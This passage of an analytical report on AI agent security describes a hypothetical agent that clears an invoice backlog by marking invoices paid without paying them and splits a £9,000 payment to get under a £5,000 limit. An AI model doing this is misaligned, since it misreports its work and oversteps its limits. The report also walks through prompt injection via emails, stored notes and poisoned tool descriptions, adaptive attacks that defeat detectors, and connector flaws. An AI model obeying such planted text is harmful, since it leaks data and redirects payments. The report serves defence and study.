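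Copilot could not send emails on its own, and in this attack it only wrote an answer, so the case is closer to stage A than to stage B. But the program that displayed the answer loaded images automatically, so displaying the text sent a message to an outside server. A company that regards its assistant as text-only should check what its software does with the text.

EchoLeak was new mainly in that the victim did not have to click. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. His list includes ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. Reddy and Gujral therefore seem to overstate its novelty when they describe it as the first known case of an attacker's prompt injection extracting data from a production system, and earlier attacks as largely theoretical.

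Willison also notes that vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Microsoft's changes seem to have been similar. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes the less common links and embedded images from outside content, and customers can reportedly exclude external communications from some of Copilot's work. These fixes help, but the model may still follow the next hidden instruction, and the vendor has to find the next route out before an attacker does.

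### How one injection affects later sessions

Without stored memory, an injection can influence an agent only while the injected text is in its history. When the run ends, the company can delete the email and start again. But many agents keep notes between runs, such as a user's preferences or facts about a supplier, and the software adds these notes to later prompts.

Suppose a hostile email leads the invoice agent to save a note that a supplier has changed banks. The agent pays nothing that day, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Three weeks later the real supplier sends a real invoice, the software retrieves the note, and the agent pays the thief. A filter that checks the new invoice will find nothing wrong with it, and deleting the original email does not remove the note. The record of the later run may leave out the email and show only that the agent consulted its own notes, which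 a reviewer could mistake for good practice.

Dehghantanha classes memory corruption as persistence and treats it as enabling other attacks, because a corrupted memory does no damage until the agent acts on it. The attack requires that the agent can write to memory while it handles outside text. Some injections also contain instructions to save them again, so that they survive from one session to the next. Similarly, an attacker can plant documents in a collection that the agent searches, where they stay until somebody finds them. Agents that exchange messages can also pass an injection to each other.

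A company can limit the damage by recording where each note came from and by not letting an unverified email change payment details. Estimating how likely the attack is to work is harder, because the largest public tests of injection usually score the result after the agent's first turn. They would not count a note that causes a payment three weeks later as a success.

### How well filters and training hold up

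*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first very large test, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they typed their attack directly to the agent and in 27.1% when they hid it in outside data. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 4.2% against 36.8%. This is roughly what one would expect if developers had trained their models mainly to resist attacks from users.

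The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attempt produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised the figure to nearly 100% for most models. Because the attacks were already known to work, these rates apply to a well-prepared attacker.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Those original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that did not adapt to the defence. The new tests used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries a wording, measures how close it came to working, revises it and tries again. Against these attacks, most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time.

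- **Filters.** The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four injection detectors that they tested, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth.
- **Trained resistance.** Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of adaptive ones.
- **Prompt wording.** Marking off parts of the prompt, or repeating the user's request after the outside text, reduced success to as little as 1% on fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

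Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like dull company policy, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary email. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets, and the search attack received the detector's confidence score after each try. A criminal who emails a finance department gets no such feedback. The study therefore shows that a determined attacker can defeat these defences, but it is much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary malicious email would. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. But Willison considers the 95% detection rate that some products advertise a failing grade in web security. He is right if the attacker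 can keep trying, since getting past a 95% filter takes only 20 attempts on average.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition, held at the end of 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models through outside data. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Every model failed at least sometimes, and the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called business tools (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%).

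The attackers could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew which tool call they needed, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. But the rates are lower because an attack also had to be concealed in the agent's reply to count. About 16% of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro carry out the harmful action, and only around half of those also met the requirements for the reply. The most resistant models carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. For an invoice agent, the rates of harmful actions are a better guide than the rates that require concealment, because a stolen payment is still a loss if the agent mentions it afterwards.

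### Results from 2026

Developers now publish injection results in their system cards, and some report how many attempts the attacker had. The table combines figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success |
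|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

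Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a higher attack success rate for coding. The tests probably differ, and only figures from the same test are comparable. Results also depend heavily on the setting. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but persistent attackers usually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. An invoice agent that works through the screens of an old accounting program is more like the graphical interface case.

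Later cards report further progress. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet seen on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. On 1 September, it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. The same card also reports a weakness that the injection tests do not measure. In coding and computer-use tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, and Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow some malicious instructions.

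The tests are also changing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan's injection competition ran again in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions. Repeated rounds partly address Nasr and colleagues' objection, because developers cannot train only against last year's attacks. Gray Swan has also set up a three-week public contest against production agents, meaning models inside the software that customers use.

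### What a low miss rate adds up to

Suppose that 1% of injected emails get past every protection and cause a payment. Each one then has a 99% chance of failing. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that 100 injected emails all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

With a miss rate p and n exposures, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance still reaches the same 63%, but only after about 1,000 exposures.

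An exposure here is an email that contains an attack. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even low rates matter because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but most of those inputs will be harmless. A company that receives 10,000 emails a month might get three attacks or 300, and it needs a rough estimate of that number before it can use the formula.

Treating attempts as independent is only an approximation, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. With a 4.7% success rate for one attempt, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, eight independent attempts at 17.8% would reach 79%, but attackers needed 200. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist nearly everything, so further attempts on the hard ones achieve little.

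In an invented example, 2% of attack wordings work half the time and the rest never work, so the average success rate is 1%. If 100 emails each use a different, randomly chosen wording, the chance of at least one theft is 63%. If all 100 use the same randomly chosen wording, the chance is only 2%, but about 50 thefts will follow when the wording works. The average number of thefts is one in both cases, but dependence between the attempts makes losses rarer and much larger.

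Real attackers reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical texts that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The same text may therefore work in the same week against all the companies whose agents run on similar models. The 63% figure shows why a miss rate of 1% is not negligible, but it is not a forecast for any particular company.

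### Have newer models made injection much harder?

There is a good case that newer models resist instructions planted in outside text better than older ones. Dziemian and colleagues ran the same 2,679 previously successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro, and the success rate fell from 45% to 16%. In Anthropic's adaptive coding test, the success rate against Fable 5 was about a fifth of the rate against Opus 4.8. If those rates applied to each exposure independently, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures would fall from 88% for Opus 4.8 to 34% for Fable 5. The tests also favor attackers, who often get many attempts and detailed knowledge of the agent's task. In June 2025, Willison wrote that a model would very likely obey a plain instruction on a web page to email out private data. Developers have since replaced the models he was describing, and such a crude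 attack would probably fail against the best current ones.

But a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is also more resistant. Across the models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, capability correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The developer's training methods seem to matter more. Most of the detailed 2026 figures also come from one developer, and they are best for coding.

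The improvement is real and may be enough for an agent that only edits code under review, but it is not enough for one that can send money to a new account based on an email. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, conclude that training models to resist injection is not enough by itself. They call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses its actions.

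## What can go wrong in the tools, connectors and credentials?

In EchoLeak, a filter checked the malicious email but failed to block it. Attackers can also target the systems around the model, such as the program that describes its tools or the account used for its payments. A content filter may miss these attacks because no hostile message reaches the model or because the damage happens before the filter runs.

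### How a tool request reaches an outside service

Suppose the company's invoice agent uses MCP to reach the accounting system. A client, which is part of the agent's program, connects to server software that offers the accounting system's functions as tools. The server may run on a remote machine or on the user's own computer, where the client starts it by running a command from a settings file. The client first requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description, and the parameters the tool needs, such as a supplier number and an amount. The client adds these entries to the prompt, and the model usually has little other information when it chooses a tool and fills in the parameters.

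When the model requests a payment, the client passes the request to the server, which submits it with a login or an access token (a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password). If the server uses the clerk's own login, the clerk's limits still apply. An account shared by every employee's agent is easier to set up, but anyone who can direct one of those agents gets all the account's permissions.

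### Approving a tool whose description can change

Users rarely read the full tool descriptions that the model receives. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The company, which sells security software for agents, connected the coding agent Cursor to a server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description also contained hidden instructions, which the agent followed. It read private login keys and a settings file on the user's computer and sent both to the server in an extra parameter. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box did not show the stolen data.

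In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and to a malicious server. A description on the malicious server made the agent send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool for this to happen. A log would show an ordinary call to the trusted email tool, so only someone who checked the recipient's address would notice the change.

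Some clients ask the user to approve each server at installation. That approval still applies if the server later sends a different description, so the model follows new text that the user never approved.

Invariant Labs reported no vendor fix. It recommended that clients show users the full tool descriptions, restrict the flow of data between servers, and "pin" each tool. To pin a tool, the client calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the description changes, and checks it before each use. Pinning catches later changes, but not a description that was malicious from the start. The company later released a scanner, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan*, that looks for hidden instructions and for descriptions that have changed since approval.

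### A connector that did not check who was calling

Azure MCP Server connects agents to Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in it (CVE-2026-32211). *Azure MCP Server Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a critical function lacked authentication, so an attacker could obtain information over the network without logging in or relying on any action by a user. The attack did not need a prompt, email or model, so better refusal training or filtering would not have prevented it.

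Two Microsoft employees found the flaw. Microsoft runs the affected service, so it could fix the flaw for all customers at once, and did so before publishing the notice. The notice does not identify the function or the information at risk. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-32211* (2026), an entry in a database kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists severity scores of 9.1 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher because it assumed that an attacker could also alter data.

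A customer could not have found this flaw by testing its own agent. A month earlier, Microsoft had disclosed another flaw in the same product, which authentication alone would not have prevented. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26118* (2026) describes that earlier flaw, which let an attacker who already had some access gain more. It was a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, in a form that web programmers knew long before language models.

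### Project settings that took effect before the user agreed

Anthropic's Claude Code reads some settings from the project folder so that everyone on a team gets the same configuration. Anyone who can add files to the project can therefore change those settings. The protection is a dialog in which developers choose whether to trust a project when they open it.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three flaws in Claude Code. The first involves hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points, such as when Claude Code starts. A dialog said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", but once a developer had accepted it, the project's hooks ran without further confirmation. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

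They then found a way to run commands without any consent, which became CVE-2025-59536. A project could list MCP servers and approve them in advance through its own settings. Claude Code started those servers immediately, so an attacker's command ran before the developer could read the trust dialog. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no server from a project starts until the user agrees, regardless of the project's settings. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), lists 1.0.111 as the first safe version.

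The last flaw let a project change the address where Claude Code sent its requests. The program contacted that address before the developer answered the dialog, and every request included the developer's access key. A thief with the key might also reach files colleagues had stored in a shared workspace. Claude Code now waits for consent before it sends anything.

Anthropic fixed the three flaws 36, 19 and 61 days after Check Point reported them. Each fix closed one route but left others open. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records another way for project files to run commands before the dialog, through a separate program that Claude Code used at start-up.

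Amazon's coding assistant had a similar problem. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports that commands in a project's configuration could run automatically once a user had agreed to trust the project. This is less serious than running them before consent, but a developer who agrees to trust a project may only mean to let the assistant read it.

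### A compromised release

In a separate incident in July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the same Amazon assistant's extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. The process that built the extension used an access token for GitHub, which hosts the source code, that was "inappropriately scoped", according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker used the token to change the source code, and the change went automatically into version 1.84.0.

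Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the added code would have called Amazon's command-line agent on the user's computer whenever the extension started, but a syntax error made it fail. AWS replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0. The attack reached customers through the official release channel, which they were relying on for protection.

This case and CVE-2025-59536 call for opposite update policies. A company that approved each new version of the Amazon extension before installing it might have avoided 1.84.0. The same policy would have delayed the Claude Code fix, which users with automatic updates received without doing anything. A company that pins tool versions therefore also needs a way to install security fixes quickly.

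### What a content filter could have seen

| Case | Text available to a filter on messages | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tool description | None, unless the filter also reads tool descriptions | PolicyLayer, a vendor, found no publicly named victim by April 2026 |
| Azure MCP Server | None; the attacker contacts the server directly | Microsoft recorded no exploitation |
| Claude Code settings | None; the command runs before the conversation starts | MITRE's entry recorded no exploitation in October 2025 |
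| Amazon Q release | Perhaps the instruction to the command-line agent, if a filter ran there | None; AWS found that the code could not run |

The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring. Researchers or the vendors' staff found three of these problems first. The fourth reached customers in a release, but a typing mistake stopped it.

### Permissions that are too broad or out of date

A permission is excessive if it allows more than the task requires. A build process usually has to read source code but seldom has to change it, so a narrower token would probably have stopped the attack on Amazon's extension. Dehghantanha lists over-broad tokens as the typical precondition for attacks on an agent's cloud connections. These attacks can let an attacker move into other systems or run up large bills. At the invoice company, the agent might inherit an old service account that can create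 suppliers, edit bank details and make payments. The agent only needs to make payments, but an attacker who injected an instruction could use all three permissions.

Excessive permissions are easy to miss because the agent works normally with them, whereas a permission that is too narrow makes a task fail and somebody complains.

A stale permission was right when someone granted it and no longer is. The agent may keep a login after a project ends, or keep acting for an employee who has moved to another department. A less visible version occurs inside the agent's own software. When the agent starts, the software checks whether it may use each tool, stores the answer, and reuses it for every later call. For a tool d, it computes

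allow(d), once, at start-up.

But whether a payment is acceptable depends on much more than the tool:

allow(p, d, v, u, s), at the time of the call,

where u and s are again the arguments and the state of the outside world, p is the person the agent is acting for, and v is the current version of the tool's description. Suppose that at nine o'clock the clerk allows the payment tool for an invoice from a known supplier. At three o'clock the agent calls it again with a new account number from an email. The stored answer is still "allow", although u has changed and the clerk has never seen the new account. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

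The same error occurs in Invariant Labs' report, where the altered description changes v. An employee's departure changes p, and a supplier's removal from the approved list changes s.

Reusing decisions makes sense because a person who has to confirm 200 calls a day will soon confirm them without reading. But software can repeat most of the check without asking anyone, for example by comparing the account number with the supplier's record, and ask the clerk only when something has changed.

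*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) points out that protocols such as MCP standardise how agents connect to tools, but leave the surrounding system to decide who authorises an action, what limits apply and how to record the decision. The software described in the paper treats each tool call as a proposal that the host application must authorise before anything happens. The paper makes no formal safety claim for this software. A company that buys a connector should therefore find out which part of its system authorises actions, because the suppliers of the model and the connector may each assume that the other does this.

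### How common are flaws in agent frameworks?

Four cases cannot show how often agent software has such flaws. The most systematic figure comes from an older study that Dehghantanha cites, which found 19 remote-code-execution flaws in 11 agent frameworks (ready-made code for building agents) and built working exploits. Such flaws let an outsider run commands on the machine that hosts the agent.

Such flaws often arise when a framework runs code that the model has written. If an attacker can influence the model's text, and the framework neither checks nor isolates the code, the attacker can run commands through the model. Tools can also have older kinds of faults, such as pasting an argument directly into a command. Dehghantanha therefore recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validating everything it writes before running it.

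The 19 flaws are good evidence that the problem extended beyond one careless developer. The count does not show how likely a particular framework is to be vulnerable today, because developers may have fixed those flaws and newer frameworks have features that did not exist then. It also does not show how many companies used the vulnerable functions or whether their agents had valuable permissions.

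Public vulnerability catalogues cannot show how common these flaws are, because the number of entries depends on how hard people look and how much vendors disclose. Microsoft published CVE-2026-32211 even though customers did not need to do anything, and said it did so for transparency. A vendor that silently fixed the same flaw in its own service would have fewer entries without being any more secure.

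Research on agents has also concentrated on the model. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work published mainly from 2022 to 2025 and found few studies of the security of a whole agent framework. It found that defences for prompts were well developed, while research on interactions among several agents was still exploratory. An organisation can therefore find detailed figures on how often a model resists injection, but almost nothing comparable on the connectors it uses.

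### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency history. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's preliminary report describes months of preparation, and one step used an AI tool that belonged to Binance.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the early stages of the attack. In June, an employee trying to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team.

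In September, a fake recruiter approached another engineer and set a test assignment that contained malicious code. The code replaced a real development tool on the engineer's computer with a version that took commands from the attackers. On 20 October, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. They eventually reached a service that authorises wallet transactions and took the money on 29 October, according to Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026).

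By 3 November, Binance counted about $2.85 billion in assets as frozen or intercepted, though not necessarily returned. It also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, as Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*.

Landymore's headline misleadingly blames employees who let AI write their code ("vibe coding"). The June employee was looking for an AI tool, but the harm came from a false advertisement for ordinary software. The September attack began with a job interview.

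### Old faults or a new problem?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attackers used almost entirely conventional methods: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. In Segal's view, the only new element was that the victim had AI tools that an intruder could use.

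Most of the published cases involve familiar security problems. Web developers have long dealt with missing authentication and over-broad tokens. Software that runs commands from an untrusted folder is also an old problem, and even Invariant Labs compares altered tool descriptions to software packages that become malicious after people have started using them. Most of the remedies are familiar too. Segal recommends running unknown code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. This would have blocked the September attack whether or not the engineer suspected anything.

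Dehghantanha takes the opposite view, that agents have a "qualitatively different" attack surface. An agent blurs the boundaries between the model, the data it reads and the machine that carries out its requests, so a weakness can come from the combination even when each part seems sound. The email test in Invariant Labs' report supports this. Having both servers' descriptions in the same prompt was enough for the malicious server's description to change where the email server sent email. In an ordinary program, a programmer would have had to write code to make that happen. The malicious server had no login for the email server and no connection to it, so a security review that checked each server's permissions separately would have found nothing wrong.

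The Binance theft supports this view less than its headlines suggest. If the attackers simply used an engineer's account to run commands on colleagues' computers through the internal AI tool, an ordinary deployment program with the same permissions would have worked just as well. The model would matter more if it found a route the attackers had missed, or if they manipulated it into exceeding its rules. As Makhana Mornings notes, Binance's report does not establish that an AI system planned or carried out the theft on its own.

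Whether attackers themselves use AI is a separate debate. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe these groups use it to research targets and deceive people. This is compatible with Segal's position, since attackers can use a model for a job that does not require one.

Segal is right about how most of these attacks get in, and a company that has not checked its tokens and logins should do that first. But those checks would miss a connector that has no permissions of its own and influences the agent through its description. The company also has to treat every tool description as an instruction to its agent and find out who can change it.

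## How can a series of permitted steps end in harm?

An agent can also do harm when its connectors are sound and it has only the permissions its job requires. Each tool call passes its own check, but the order or combination of the calls causes harm.

### Three permitted calls

Suppose the invoice agent at stage B is allowed to read contracts, update suppliers' contact records and submit payments. Each contact record holds the supplier's phone number, email address and bank account. The agent needs all three permissions, since suppliers sometimes change banks. Before a payment goes out, ordinary code compares the account number in the request with the one in the record.

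An email arrives with new bank details for a supplier. The agent reads the contract and confirms that the supplier and the amount are genuine. It updates the contact record and then submits the payment. The code compares the account with the record and finds a match, because the agent has just changed the record. The same check would have stopped a payment to the new account before the update.

The email may come from a thief, which would make this a case of indirect prompt injection. Or it could be a genuine email from another supplier with a similar name, and the agent matched the email to the wrong record.

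A check that judges calls separately approves a trajectory with the tool calls a₁ to a_T if

allow(a₁) and allow(a₂) and … and allow(a_T).

Checking the current state of the outside world before each call does not catch the bad payment, because the agent's own earlier call produced that state. Catching it requires knowing who last changed the record and on what evidence, and that information is in the trajectory.

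Repeated calls can cause the same problem. A payment may go through but the tool reports a timeout. If the agent then tries again, the company pays twice, even though each request is correct on its own.

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that one way tool use can fail is when plausible calls combine into an unsafe workflow. According to *TRACE* (2026), many tool-safety benchmarks test whether a call obeys explicit rules, but the evidence of danger in a long trajectory may be a gradual drift from what the user wanted, or a few clues far apart.

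A company can write a rule against a sequence it has anticipated, such as a rule that holds any payment to an account that changed during the same run. Such rules take little effort and are worth having. But three tools allow 27 different three-step sequences and 20 tools allow 8,000, without counting differences in what the calls contain. Nobody will write a rule for each, so researchers have tested whether a classifier can judge the whole trajectory.

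### How agents do on multi-step tasks under attack

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen et al., 2025) contains 245 tasks on real MCP servers in finance, navigation, code management, web browsing and search. Each task combined an ordinary goal with one of 20 types of attack. The attack could be in a tool's description or output, in the program that connects the agent to its tools, or in the user's request. Agents had up to 20 rounds of reasoning and action per task, and automated checks recorded separately whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal were met. In one example, the user asked about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, but an altered tool description switched the lookup to Tesla, so the agent planned correctly and still gave an answer about the wrong company.

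Across 13 models, attacks succeeded in 29.8% (Qwen3-235B) to 48.2% (o4-mini) of tasks. On average, they succeeded in 46.6% of financial analysis tasks and 30.3% of web search tasks. Zong and colleagues suspect that financial tasks are more vulnerable because they involve longer series of tool calls, which give an attack more chances to redirect a call. That is plausible, but the two domains also differed in their tools and data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

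A safety warning in the prompt barely lowered the overall attack success rate, from 39.9% to 38.7%, and the change was not statistically significant. The warning reduced credential theft by 21 percentage points, but attacks that used a malicious tool with a name similar to a trusted one succeeded 9 points more often. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, safety instructions had a much larger effect on forbidden calls, probably because the users there asked for recognisably forbidden things, whereas a warning does little to help a model spot an attack when every step looks ordinary.

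These models date from 2025 and completed only 9% to 21% of the tasks, so the attack rates may not hold for current agents. Models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks (r = −0.57), but with only 13 models this is weak evidence of a trade-off, and there was a slight tendency in the opposite direction in Dziemian and colleagues' injection competition.

### How well can a classifier judge a whole trajectory?

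A guard model is a model that filters content. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) explains that developers mainly used guards to moderate content, and that recent work extends them to agents' trajectories.

In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well classifiers distinguish safe trajectories from unsafe ones. They generated 1,000 trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, with an average of nine turns. They wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios. The agent caused harm in the unsafe version, and in the safe version the risk was absent or the agent handled it properly. In some trajectories, a risk that entered early took effect only several turns later. Five reviewers audited the labels. Each classifier then received the finished records and labelled them safe or unsafe.

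| Classifier | Kind | Unsafe trajectories caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 87.1% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model | 71.0% | 79.3% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Guard trained on trajectories | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| ShieldAgent | Guard for agents' actions | 81.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Content guard | 30.9% | 63.8% |
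| Llama Guard 3 | Content guard | 3.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Guard | Content guard | 0.4% | 40.0% |

The content guards missed almost all of the 497 unsafe trajectories. Llama Guard 3 caught about 19 and Qwen3-Guard about two. Llama Guard 3's alarms were usually correct, so an organisation that reviewed only those alarms would think it worked very well.

GPT-5.4 caught about 433 unsafe trajectories but also flagged about 199 of the 503 safe ones, or 40%. If the invoice agent completed 10,000 runs a month and 10 were harmful, a classifier with these error rates would flag about nine harmful runs and nearly 4,000 harmless ones, far more than a finance department could review carefully. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on routine invoices, because many of ATBench's safe trajectories were designed to resemble unsafe ones. But even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms a month,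 compared with nine correct ones.

The much stronger models released since GPT-5.4 would probably score higher. Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. GPT-5.2 judged 90.8% of cases correctly on an older benchmark, R-Judge, and 69.0% on ATBench, so a vendor's accuracy figure means little without the name of the test.

After an alarm, someone has to find out what to repair, and the classifiers were much worse at this. GPT-5.4 named the correct source of the risk in 33.6% of unsafe trajectories and the correct type of failure in 13.5%. Human reviewers agreed on the type of failure only 67.3% of the time, so vague categories explain some of the low score. Three of the four classifiers that Li and colleagues examined in detail almost never identified a malicious tool as the source. All the trajectories are synthetic, though human raters scored their realism at 4.09 out of 5 on average.

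*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why content guards do so poorly. The study tested 13 general models and seven specialised guards on more than 1,000 examples of multi-step tool use, covering 12 kinds of risk. The general models consistently outperformed the specialised guards. Accuracy correlated with skill at handling structured data (0.79), which is the format of tool calls, but had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks. A guard can therefore be excellent at resisting jailbreaks and still be a poor choice for monitoring an agent's payments.

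Length by itself is probably not the main difficulty, though the two benchmarks' results on it seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy held up over longer trajectories and even improved in the later stages, when the classifier could judge the agent's actions as well as its tool descriptions. Most models did worse on ATBench than on R-Judge, which has shorter trajectories, but ATBench also uses far more tools and often puts several turns between the cause of a harm and its effect.

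*SciTrace* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for agents that assist with scientific research. Its trajectory-level check detected 63 of 80 "compositional escapes", which are harms that arise from a combination of steps. The detection rate ranged from 64% in information science to 83% in biology and medicine. The test used one older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the detection rate does not measure how much legitimate research the check would interrupt.

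A classifier that receives only finished trajectories cannot stop a payment. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard that judges each call before it runs, using the history as well as the call:

verdict on call t = guard(proposed call, history so far, user's request)

The guard checks whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call itself is safe. It could catch the bad payment in the supplier example because the history includes the email and the change to the record. But *ToolSafe* treats a harmful request and a link to an attack as especially strong signs of danger, and neither is present when an honest user makes an ordinary request and nobody is attacking.

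### Harm without an attacker

Most of this research is about attacks. Every task in MCP-SafetyBench includes one. ATBench lists eight sources of risk, and only two clearly need no attacker: false or outdated information, and the agent's own faulty reasoning. The scores above may therefore be of little use for judging agents that go wrong without an attacker.

Suppose the company tells its agent to clear the backlog of unpaid invoices by Friday. The agent might misread the goal and pay invoices that the company is disputing. Or it might take a shortcut and mark the invoices as paid without paying them. If the payment tool rejects a £9,000 invoice because of a £5,000 limit, the agent might get around the limit by submitting two payments of £4,500. How much such mistakes matter depends largely on whether somebody can undo them. A clerk can correct an invoice's status, but may not be able to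 recover a payment.

Xu and colleagues give a general formula for what a developer wants from an agent, which shows how shortcuts can arise:

maximise the expected value of R_task − λ · Cost(τ)

Here R_task is the reward for completing the task, τ is the trajectory, and λ sets how much costs count against success. Cost can include the number of calls, delay, fees and risk. If it includes only calls and fees, an action that harms a stranger is penalized no more than any other call, and the best trajectory by this measure may include such an action. Someone has to specify which risks count, and few people would think to list "removing other customers from a queue". The formula is a general sketch and does not describe how developers trained the agents in the following cases.

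### Replit's deleted database

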